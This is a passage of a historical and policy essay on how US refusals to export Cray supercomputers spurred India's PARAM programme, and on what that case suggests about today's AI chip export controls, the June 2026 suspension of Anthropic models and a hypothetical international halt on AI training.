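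The National Supercomputing Mission planned to change this by building machines with an Indian-designed processor in its second phase, by April 2021. In 2023 C-DAC presented its design for such a chip, a 96-core processor called AUM. AUM uses cores from the British company Arm, and C-DAC planned to have TSMC manufacture it in Taiwan. ANURAG's ANUCO chip had also depended on a foreign factory three decades earlier. None of the six systems in the 2026 table uses AUM.

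C-DAC has completed smaller processors, including DHRUV64, a two-core chip announced in December 2025. It runs at 1 GHz and suits industrial and communications equipment, not supercomputers. C-DAC has also developed a network called Trinetra to connect nodes, but both of its Rudra machines on the 2026 list use InfiniBand.

LineShine, by contrast, uses a custom platform with its own LX2 processors and a proprietary network called LingQi, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

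## Did the refusal delay or accelerate Indian computing?

The refusal both delayed and accelerated Indian computing. It kept a fast computer from Indian weather forecasters for about two years and from university scientists for three or four. India probably also learned to design parallel computers a few years sooner because of it. The refusal made no difference to India's ability to manufacture chips.

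To separate these effects, suppose the United States had delivered both the X-MP/24 and Cray No. 1205 soon after India asked for them. Suppose also that it had attached safeguards like those on the X-MP/14, since there is no record of an American offer without them.

| Capability | What happened | With prompt sales | Effect of refusal and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: weather centre | One-processor Cray in March 1989 | Two-processor Cray in 1986 or 1987 | About 2 years lost |
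| Access: Indian Institute of Science | IBM supercomputer in 1994 | Cray No. 1205 in 1990 or 1991 | 3 to 4 years lost |
| Access: other laboratories | About 20 PARAMs by October 1993 | Similar power from workstations by about 1995 | 0 to 4 years gained |
| Skill to design fast machines | PARAM 8000 in 1991 | A comparable machine between 1991 and 1996 | 0 to 5 years gained, most likely 2 or 3 |
| Ability to make their chips | None | None | No change |

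Each estimate rests on the dates of one or two machines and could be a year out in either direction.

### Access to fast machines

India was asking for a supercomputer by early 1985, and the Cray X-MP/14 it eventually received went into service 17 months after the two governments signed the agreement for it. If the United States had agreed in 1985, the same interval would have put a Cray into service in Delhi between mid-1986 and mid-1987. NCMRWF inaugurated its X-MP/14 in March 1989. Goodman and colleagues report an X-MP at the Indian weather bureau as early as 1986, but the centre's own date is better evidence and fits the date of the agreement.

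The delay hurt forecasters more than the missing second processor did, because they could still finish a forecast the same day with one processor, and the centre may have got a second one later.

The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore lost more time. Its application was pending by April 1990, so even an approval at the end of the 297 days allowed would have released No. 1205 by early 1991, but the institute waited until 1994 for its IBM computer. In *Cray RPi*, a former physics student recalls that in about 1990 the institute had prepared for the Cray by building a multi-storey supercomputer centre with a cooling tower beside it, and that the physics department expected to run short of liquid nitrogen once the machine arrived. The writer thinks it was to be a Cray-1, but this is probably a mistake, since Cray had built an X-MP for the institute.

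The institute could make up the lost calculations, but not the experience that students and researchers would have gained in the meantime. The Cray, No. 1205, would have sustained about 120 MFLOPS. If the IBM machine sustained a fifth of its 1.4 GFLOPS, or 280 MFLOPS, it could do three years of the Cray's work in about 15 months.

Other laboratories gained from PARAM. Most got much less power than a Cray would have given them, but few could have expected to get a Cray. Geospatial World reports that an eight-node PARAM at India's space agency processed a satellite radar image in 40 minutes, compared with eight hours on the older system, a VAX-11/780 minicomputer with an added vector processor. The agency's rocket centre, the Vikram Sarabhai Space Centre, also used a PARAM. A Cray under American safeguards would have helped neither group, because the United States barred the weather Cray from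 space research.

This gain could not last long. Goodman and colleagues observed that by 1995 a single-processor workstation could match one processor of the Cray Y-MP, the X-MP's faster successor. A laboratory that bought a PARAM between 1991 and 1993 therefore got its computing power two to four years before a desktop machine could have provided as much.

### Scarcity and the habit of writing large programs

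Venkataraman, who led the defence ministry's PACE project, thought the shortage of computers had done damage that new machines could not quickly repair. In about 1963 the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Bombay acquired a CDC 3600, a large American mainframe. It gave Indian scientists computing power of an international standard, and they took up Fortran, the main scientific programming language. But India bought few large machines after that, and users overloaded the ones it had. More and more people learned to program, but hardly anyone wrote large programs.

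Indian laboratories got used to buying their programs abroad. Sellers delivered only the executable, the version that a computer runs, and kept the source code, without which Indian engineers could use a program but not extend it. Venkataraman wrote that they had learned to become "competent drivers instead of designers". In aerospace, companies would not sell their most valuable programs at any price. He contrasted India with Japan, which had about 150 vector supercomputers at the end of 1991 and paid its own programmers to write engineering software.

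Venkataraman was describing what he had seen, and he does not count the programs written. His explanation is plausible, because nobody can develop a large program without a machine that will run it. But it is weak evidence that the refusal of the X-MP/24 in particular delayed Indian computing. The shortage had already lasted more than a decade, and only one of the four causes he lists was American. The X-MP/24 would have gone to a weather centre that ran one forecasting program. The loss of No. 1205 probably mattered more, because a whole faculty would have written programs for it, and its absence prolonged the shortage by three or four years.

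Hardware may not have been the only obstacle. In the participant's memoir *History of computer and IT in India 1965 to 2005*, dksubra (2026) recalls that the Electronics Corporation of India and another firm, Nelco, made minicomputers partly to spread computing in universities and laboratories. But dksubra says none of these institutions thought of using computers in research, so they built up no skills. That claim is too sweeping, since NAL was already calculating air flow on its UNIVAC. If it is even partly true, one or two Crays would not have changed the habits of most Indian laboratories.

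The shortage of supercomputers held back the writing of large programs in general, but it also pushed Indian scientists towards parallel programming, which every supercomputer user eventually had to learn. Venkataraman noticed that American scientists were slow to take up parallel computers because they could always get time on a Cray and saw no reason to rewrite their programs. Few Indian scientists had that choice. C-DAC's applications work involved more than 20 universities, laboratories and companies, according to Patnaik, and their staff had to learn to divide a program among many nodes.

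### Would India have built PARAM without the refusal?

Even without the refusal, India would almost certainly have built some parallel computers. NAL had Flosolver running in December 1986, three months before the United States offered the smaller Cray. The nuclear laboratory BARC and the designers of the combat aircraft would still have needed their own machines, ANUPAM and PACE, because safeguards would have kept them off both Crays. Later versions of those machines reached roughly the sustained speed of an X-MP between about 1994 and 1996. The PARAM 8000 had done so in 1991, so C-DAC put India at most five years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

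Nor did engineers need an embargo to think of the design. Others were connecting microprocessors in the same way at the same time.

| Country or region | Access to Crays in the 1980s | Parallel computers by the early 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | Could buy them | Machines comparable to PARAM |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | Embargoed | Many small transputer systems, typically of 7 to 32 processors |
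| China | Restricted | Projects at a dozen or more institutes, many with transputers |
| India | One, with safeguards | PARAM 8000, with 256 transputers |
| Pakistan | Reportedly refused | No known equivalent of PARAM |

Patnaik compared PARAM with the machines of European groups in countries that could buy Crays. Cheap transputers were enough to make the design attractive even without an export refusal.

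Pakistan's experience suggests that being refused a Cray was not a sufficient reason for a country to build its own supercomputer either. Pakistan reportedly failed to get Crays in the 1980s as well, but there is no record of a national machine like PARAM in the decade that followed. In 2012 its fastest known computer had a peak speed of 132,000 GFLOPS, only slightly more than India's EKA had sustained on Linpack five years earlier. This comparison is weak evidence because Pakistan is much smaller than India and had fewer engineers, its weapons laboratories reveal little about their computers, and it is unclear from accounts of the refusal which Cray it wanted or when it applied.

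Russia is a more useful comparison because it had plenty of expertise. Soviet engineers had been developing computers with several processors since the early 1960s, and the embargo gave them a strong reason to continue. Goodman and colleagues found that after the Soviet economy collapsed, nearly all of these projects ended or continued without enough money to build anything. One design passed its official tests in about 1990, but its makers built only four machines because nobody could pay for more.

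India's programme had steady funding when it needed it, so the refusal's effect depends largely on whether the government would have paid for C-DAC without the Cray dispute. There are reasons to think it would have. Rajiv Gandhi's government was already funding technology missions, projects with a fixed goal and deadline, and it had contracted C-DOT to build CHIPPS a month before C-DAC opened. Venkataraman credited the projects to a "brief visionary wave" of the late 1980s and noted that they were cheap, costing far less than India was spending on security for VIPs by 1996.

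The strongest evidence that the refusal accelerated Indian computing is that NAL could not get enough money for Flosolver, which already worked, while C-DAC received a large budget before it had built anything. Several accounts also link the money to the dispute. Goodman and colleagues write that Indians turned to their own designs because foreign supercomputers were expensive and came with extensive conditions. dksubra writes in a memoir that the government set up C-DAC because the Indian Institute of Science could not buy a Cray or a Control Data machine.

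Without the dispute, the government would probably still have paid for several projects the size of CHIPPS or PACE. It seems less likely to have founded a new national centre in 1988 if a two-processor Cray had been running in Delhi for a year and another was on offer to Bangalore. Officials who opposed the expense could have argued that the Crays were enough. C-DAC might have started two or three years later, with less money, or not at all.

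### How long did the advantage last?

Cray's return to India in 1996 suggests roughly how Indian designers might have fared if the United States had approved sales promptly. Martin and Raghuram reported that BARC planned to buy a Cray despite having ANUPAM, and that C-DAC lost several key engineers to Silicon Graphics, which now sold Crays. C-DAC survived because by then it had customers, a trained staff and a product. If Crays had been freely available in 1988, it would have faced the same competition without any of these.

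Venkataraman was worried about the designers' future even before Cray's return. In May 1996 he complained that the first round of projects had not led to a coordinated second one, and he feared that India would lose much of what it had learned. C-DAC did go on to build faster machines. But DQ Week's *the supercomputer commodity*, an undated trade article probably from about 2007, counted eight computers in India on the TOP500 list, none of them Indian-made. IBM had supplied six and Hewlett-Packard two. In Kuvelkar's 2019 list of India's ten fastest computers, Crays at the two weather institutes came first and second, and the only PARAM was seventh, with about a tenth of the leader's speed.

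By then, Indian buyers could get faster machines from abroad, so they had less use for the skill C-DAC had built up. There were also wider causes. MIT's *The tech revolution that wasn't* describes the work of Banerjee, a historian who studies why India did not become a computer maker after forcing out IBM. Banerjee points to changing government ambitions and the power of global capital, neither of which depended on whether the United States allowed the export of a particular Cray.

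An Indian study, Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), is more optimistic, arguing that countries like India can turn denial into a lasting advantage by building up their own abilities. But its account of supercomputing starts with the American sanctions of May 1998 and leaves out the Cray dispute. Goswami writes that India had few supercomputing strengths at the time, although C-DAC had unveiled the 100-GFLOPS PARAM 10000 six weeks before the nuclear tests. The study also lists C-DAC among the results of the National Supercomputing Mission of 2015, but the centre was founded 27 years earlier.

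The history suggests that India gained most from being denied American supercomputers between 1988 and the mid-1990s, when it had no easy alternative to building its own. The 1998 sanctions explain little of the 2015 mission, because 17 years separate them and American companies sold India fast computers for most of that time.

### The ability to make chips

Neither Cray would have brought India closer to making its own processors. Cray sold its customers a finished machine and help running it. Indian staff would have learned a great deal about vector programming from operating one, but nothing about running a chip factory.

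Building PARAM did not teach Indian engineers to manufacture processors. C-DAC bought its processors because India had no factory that could make them. The nearest thing to a gain from the refusal was ANUCO, the arithmetic chip ANURAG designed for PACE. But even if the United States had sold India the X-MP/24, safeguards would have barred the combat aircraft's designers from using it, so ANURAG would probably have designed ANUCO anyway.

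India has remained short of chip factories through every change in export policy. India's Press Information Bureau puts the Indian share of the value at 40 per cent in the second phase of the National Supercomputing Mission, while Goswami gives about 50 per cent. The government still lists the design and manufacture of key components as an aim for the third phase.

### The argument of 1993

Three Americans drew different lessons from the loss of No. 1205 when Auerbach interviewed them in March 1993. Lisa Kjaer of Cray said that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce, a former government specialist on export controls, called the affair a "horror story" that had hurt both American trade and the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Gary Milhollin said that India's need to develop its own supercomputer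 "vindicates our policy".

Kjaer was right that Cray had a new competitor in India, but the dispute over No. 1205 did not create it. C-DAC had been at work for well over a year when the Bangalore application became public, and it delivered the PARAM 8000 while that application was still pending. Her claim fits the earlier dispute over the weather computer better, but even there she exaggerated the damage. C-DAC's sales over five years probably about equaled what Cray lost by failing to sell one computer. Two of C-DAC's four known exports went to Russia, where CoCom's rules still restricted Cray. Cray's serious competition came from American companies such as IBM and Silicon Graphics, whose microprocessor-based machines were not a result of India's dispute with Washington.

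Workman's point about trade is easy to accept, since Cray had a $10 million machine in its factory that nobody wanted. His more interesting point is that American monitors could watch how Indians used a Cray, but India could use a PARAM as it liked, including for nuclear work, and could sell one to countries such as Iran, Iraq or Libya. The published lists of buyers show no such sale, but India did use a PARAM at its rocket centre without American safeguards.

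Workman's argument counts against the refusal only if a sale would have kept India from building the unmonitored machines. Selling No. 1205 could not have prevented this, because the PARAM 8000 was finished within about 16 months of the application and BARC would have built ANUPAM anyway. A prompt sale of the X-MP/24 in 1985 might have, if it had led the government to do without C-DAC. The argument therefore applies better to the first dispute than to the one Workman was discussing.

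Milhollin added that a man's ability to make his own pistol is no reason to sell him an assault rifle. The comparison fit the newest Crays, which were much faster than any PARAM. But it did not fit No. 1205, the machine officials had to decide on in 1992, because the PARAM 8000 roughly matched its sustained speed.

His claim of vindication is also weak because almost any result would have supported it. If India had failed to build a supercomputer, he could have said that the policy had prevented it from getting one. A fairer test is whether the policy slowed India's progress or made it more expensive. Goodman and colleagues doubted that the controls could last, but still thought it served American interests to make potential adversaries spend more money, effort and time on technology. C-DAC did spend somewhat more on building a machine of similar speed than the X-MP/14 had cost.

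But most of that harm fell on civilians. The university scientists in Bangalore waited years for a fast machine, and C-DAC's engineers spent three years building one. BARC, which developed the nuclear devices, had its first ANUPAM computer in 1992. If the aim was to slow India's weapons designers, the refusal of No. 1205 was an indirect and rather poor way to do it.

### Would an outright refusal have been different?

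The United States sold India's weather centre a smaller Cray after a long delay, and left the Bangalore application undecided for more than 950 days. It never simply refused India, and the effects of these two policies differed considerably from each other and from those of a complete embargo.

The partial sale, of an X-MP/14, probably gave Indian forecasters a supercomputer about eight years earlier than they would otherwise have had one. Without it, they would probably have waited until 1996, when the United States began to let Indian civilian buyers have much faster computers without a licence, and then another year for ordering and installation. An Indian machine would probably not have filled the gap, since ANUPAM began producing daily forecasts only in about 2000, though more pressure might have sped up that work.

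The partial sale also helped India's computer designers by giving them a working Cray and a demanding program to test their machines against. Without a Cray in Delhi, the government would not have asked NAL for a Flosolver as a backup, though the weather service might then have wanted an Indian computer as its main machine.

A firm refusal in 1985 might have led India to start its national programme two years earlier. The computer would probably have been slower, because the engineers would have had to begin with weaker chips, like those in the first Flosolver. India might also have spent those two years trying to buy a Japanese machine.

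An early refusal would have been better for the Indian Institute of Science than an open-ended delay. The institute had a building and a budget, and for two and a half years it did not know whether to keep them for the Cray. If the United States had refused in the summer of 1990, the institute could have spent the money on something else, perhaps one of the first PARAMs in 1991.

In 1989 the United States denied Cray a licence to sell a supercomputer to the Technion, an Israeli technical university, according to *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, published by Milhollin's own organisation, the Wisconsin Project. Later a Cray was on its way to a computing centre that served Israel's leading universities, including the Technion. Scientists in both India and Israel eventually got American supercomputers, but India waited 950 days to learn that its first application had failed, longer than the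 Technion did.

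## What does the case show about denying AI chips today?

PARAM is weak evidence that a country can overcome a ban on AI chips, because C-DAC bought its processors abroad and current American controls cover processors. The Indian case is better evidence of how buyers respond to export conditions and sudden policy changes, which India has faced again since 2025.

### PARAM in the present debate

Indian writers mostly treat PARAM as a symbol of self-reliance. *Param pragya* (Subramanian, 2026), a newspaper column, describes the machine that Narendra Modi inaugurated in August 2026 as indigenously developed. The column groups it with PARAM Siddhi and PARAM Rudra as "Swadeshi", or home-made, technologies, although those two run on American chips. Goswami's 2026 study of technology denial is similarly optimistic.

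Analysts who study the chip controls are more cautious. In *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs?*, Sahu and Rao (2025) advise India to accept American security terms to get chips and, in the long run, to explore open chip designs. They do not mention PARAM. In *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, written for the same Indian think tank, the Takshashila Institution, Kotasthane (2026) considers complete self-sufficiency in AI neither achievable nor desirable, and would reserve it for military systems, intelligence analysis and critical infrastructure.

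### American limits on chips for India

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion rule. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced AI chips and controlled the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure similar to the earlier MTOPS. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts commonly use as a unit, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

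Kotasthane and others summarise the rule as a cap of 50,000 H100s on India. Sahu and Rao show that this was only one of several routes:

| Route | Limit (in H100s or their equivalent) | Who shared the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 1,700 a year | Each company |
| Individual licences | 50,000 in total to 2027, or 100,000 if India signed an agreement with Washington | The whole country |
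| Approved data-centre operators | 100,000 by 2025, 270,000 by 2026 and 320,000 by 2027 | Each operator |

The Indian government was then planning to install 10,000 to 18,000 AI chips nationwide, so even the limit on individual licences was nearly three times the upper end of its plan. Operators approved for the larger allowances had to meet American standards for cybersecurity and physical security and avoid Chinese suppliers. Sahu and Rao expected Washington to approve them only after the two governments had exchanged assurances, as they had before the sale of the X-MP/14.

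The limits never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before they were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to the trade-law bulletin *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*. The formal rescission took another 18 months. Until then, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule were still valid, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

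The replacement came into force on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government fears that buyers there will pass them on. It also restores licence requirements for groups of countries that raise security concerns. India is not one of the five countries and has been outside those groups since 2011, so an ordinary Indian buyer probably needs no licence.

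The same rule covers chips that customers use from abroad. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop buyers from getting around the controls by renting computers in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence for chips that it knows will go to a data centre supplying more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. This applies to data centres everywhere, including India.

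### Which conditions of 1988 still hold?

C-DAC succeeded partly because it could buy the parts of a supercomputer when the finished machine was hard to get. A country denied AI chips cannot do the same, because the chip is the controlled part. Buying from another country's manufacturer, as C-DAC did with the British transputer, would not solve the problem either, because the United States now claims control over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide reach of that claim in November.

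AI chips are still easier to smuggle than Crays were, but a leading AI developer needs far more chips than C-DAC did. The largest PARAM 8000 used 256 transputers, few enough to fit in a suitcase. Sahu and Rao put xAI's Colossus, then the largest publicly known AI cluster, at 100,000 H100s in January 2025.

C-DAC could also switch from Inmos to Intel when the transputer became too slow, but very few factories today can make the best AI chips. Kotasthane writes that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, is stuck at the 7-nanometre generation because it cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print finer circuits, while TSMC in Taiwan has reached 3 nanometres and beyond. In April 2026 India had one commercial chip factory and eight packaging and testing plants under construction. An Indian-designed processor such as AUM would still depend on a foreign factory, and the November rule makes it harder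 for factories to accept advanced designs from companies that Washington has not approved.

The parallel design that helped C-DAC is no longer a way around missing hardware, because every large AI cluster is already a parallel computer. Software can reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI to some extent. For example, Chinese developers have got more from weaker chips by using mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the model for each piece of text. But competitors with better chips can use the same methods, so these methods don't necessarily bring a country closer to the leaders. PARAM had the same weakness, since American companies were soon building faster parallel machines.

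The cost has changed most. C-DAC's First Mission had a budget of Rs 375 million to reach 1 GFLOPS. India's semiconductor programme is worth Rs 760 billion, about 2,000 times as much without adjusting for inflation. But the leading American AI companies spend more than that on data centres in a year, Sahdev (2026) notes in *The supercomputer India borrowed from Japan*. Sahdev puts the total capacity of India's data centres at about 1,280 megawatts. American companies are planning single AI campuses of 1,000 megawatts.

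Building a model smaller than the leading ones is still possible. In March 2026 the Indian company Sarvam AI released a model with 105 billion parameters, trained from scratch on computers in India for the country's ten most-spoken languages. Kotasthane says the model does not match the leading ones in scale but is useful for government services and other work in those languages. The IndiaAI Mission, the national programme that supported the model, relies on imported hardware, including Nvidia chips, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia Spy Row* (2026).

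### China as a test

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. China has the money, electricity and chip industry that India lacked in 1988, so if any country can now overcome such restrictions by building its own machines, China should be able to.

China's clearest success is LineShine in Shenzhen, which became the world's fastest listed supercomputer in June 2026. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes a machine with 13.79 million cores on custom Chinese processors. Each processor has 304 cores, so there are about 45,000 of them. LineShine ran the Linpack benchmark at 80 per cent of its peak speed, a high share for such a large machine. It was still ranked first in November.

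LineShine is less impressive at AI work. It came fourth on TOP500's mixed-precision test, which allows shorter, less exact numbers like those used in AI training. It was well behind El Capitan, an American machine that it beats on Linpack.

| Measure | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Linpack speed (PFLOPS) | 2,198 | 1,809 |
| Mixed-precision speed (PFLOPS) | 7,920 | 16,700 |
| Power on Linpack (megawatts) | 42.2 | 29.7 |
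| Mixed-precision speed per watt (GFLOPS) | 188 | 562 |

The last row assumes that each machine draws the same power on both tests. If so, El Capitan does three times as much of this arithmetic per unit of electricity.

LineShine's mixed-precision speed equals the peak speed of about 8,000 H100s. If H100s sustained only half their peak on the same test, LineShine would match about 16,000 of them, still far fewer than Colossus had at the start of 2025. Experts quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought the result might reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its position in AI.

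TOP500 does not identify the factory that made the processors, so LineShine is better evidence of Chinese design than of Chinese manufacturing. A single order of 45,000 processors also does not show that China can make AI chips in the quantities its companies want. Kotasthane points to Huawei, which designs AI chips and had revenue of 881 billion yuan in 2025. But Huawei also sells phones and network equipment, so the revenue figure does not show how many AI chips it produced.

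Kotasthane's main evidence that the controls have failed is the success of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. He accepts that the controls have kept China from making the most advanced chips and may have gained the United States two or three years in chipmaking. But he thinks Chinese companies have made up for much of this disadvantage with plentiful electricity, better algorithms and a large engineering workforce.

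But DeepSeek does not show that China can manage without American chips. Sahu and Rao say the company operated 10,000 Nvidia A100s and reportedly used the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s for its R1 model. Other Chinese companies train models on American chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The controls therefore let a lot of computing power through. C-DAC also relied on an American chip when it built the PARAM 8600 around an Intel processor.

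American policy has also been inconsistent. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. The US government banned it in April 2025 and allowed it again that July. In January 2026 it agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25 per cent payment. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Under conditions published in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers.

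After the H20 went back on sale in China, the Chinese government told large technology companies there to stop buying it, citing possible backdoors. Whatever the motive, the instruction left more of the market to Chinese chipmakers. Bhatkar had wanted similar protection for C-DAC when Cray machines went back on sale in India in 1996, but the Indian government did not close the market.

### The cut-off of June 2026

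On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then the newest models from the American company Anthropic. The order required the company to block foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Sahdev describes the episode as a cut-off of foreign users, as the government had demanded, but Americans lost access too.

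Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but objected that this order did not follow a transparent process set out in law. The company also had a commercial reason to object.

The United States and Japan had already restricted access by nationality in 1984, when they agreed to bar citizens of the Soviet bloc from supercomputers sold abroad. A guard could enforce that rule by checking passports at the computer room door, but not for an online service, whose users connect remotely. Customers of an online service also have no machine to keep using when access ends, whereas the Cray in New Delhi would have kept running, at least until it needed parts.

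The order put India's dependence on American technology in the news. Six days into the suspension, Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) extended the concern from chips to software and models. On 25 June S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said India had asked Washington for assurances against abrupt cut-offs, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). India wanted these assurances before building models like Claude into its public digital systems. In ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026), US under secretary Jacob Helberg describes a gradual release of models to trusted partners, which falls short of a guarantee.

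In the first week of July, India and Japan signed a memorandum that will let Indian researchers use a supercomputer at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. India will help Japan with its shortage of software engineers. Sahdev presents the agreement in a newspaper column as India's answer to the June cut-off. That is doubtful, because two governments would normally need more than three weeks to prepare such a document for a summit. The cut-off may have made the agreement more attractive, much as the Cray dispute gave new importance to parallel computers that Indian laboratories were already building. Sahdev does not name the machine or say how much time on it Indians will get.

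### States outside a halt on AI training

Some people who fear advanced AI want governments to agree to stop training more powerful models. A state that did not join the agreement could keep training them, and members might try to stop it by denying it chips.

PARAM's history gives some support for denying AI chips. C-DAC needed foreign processors, and a state without advanced chip factories would need far more of them. Few factories make advanced chips, so a small group of governments could control most of the supply, as the United States and Japan did for supercomputers in the 1980s. Delay might also be worth more in a halt than it was against India. India had already exploded a nuclear device when it asked for a Cray, whereas members of a halt would be trying to prevent something that no state had yet built. A delay of two or three years could give them time to improve safety methods or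 persuade the outsider to join.

But an outsider would keep the chips it already had, and better algorithms would let it do more with them. The foreign-availability argument of the 1990s still applies, because a halt would fix the forbidden level of AI while the computers on sale got faster. Members would have to tighten the controls as chips and algorithms improved, whereas the United States loosened its controls between 1996 and 2002 by raising its computer limits. Members might also have to limit chip production at home.

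Suppliers that refuse a sale also lose the chance to see what the buyer is doing. The United States could monitor the Cray it sold India for weather forecasting, but not PARAM. Members of a halt agreement might therefore learn more by selling an outsider a limited number of chips under inspection than by selling it none.

An AI data centre would be difficult to inspect because many customers share it, as many researchers would have shared the Bangalore Cray. The inspector's job might be easier than it would have been with the Cray in one respect, because enforcing a halt would mainly require knowing how many chips had worked on one training run and for how long, not what the calculation was for. An owner could still try to hide a large run by splitting it up.

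Suppliers would also have to keep to a common policy for years. Kotasthane advises India to be cautious about supporting American efforts to deny chips to China, because India has more choice when several countries produce good AI. He also wants India to stay out of any coalition that restricts the release of open models. A country with these interests might decline to enforce a halt even if it had no plans to train a dangerous model itself.

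Rewarding countries that join a halt matters as much as threatening those that stay out. India accepted American safeguards in 1987 because it got a Cray in return. After the changes in chip policy and the suspension of June 2026, a government might reasonably doubt that accepting inspections would secure its supply. Members of a halt would need to promise reliable access for civilian work, with notice before any cut-off, and give buyers some reason to believe the promise would outlast a change of administration in Washington.
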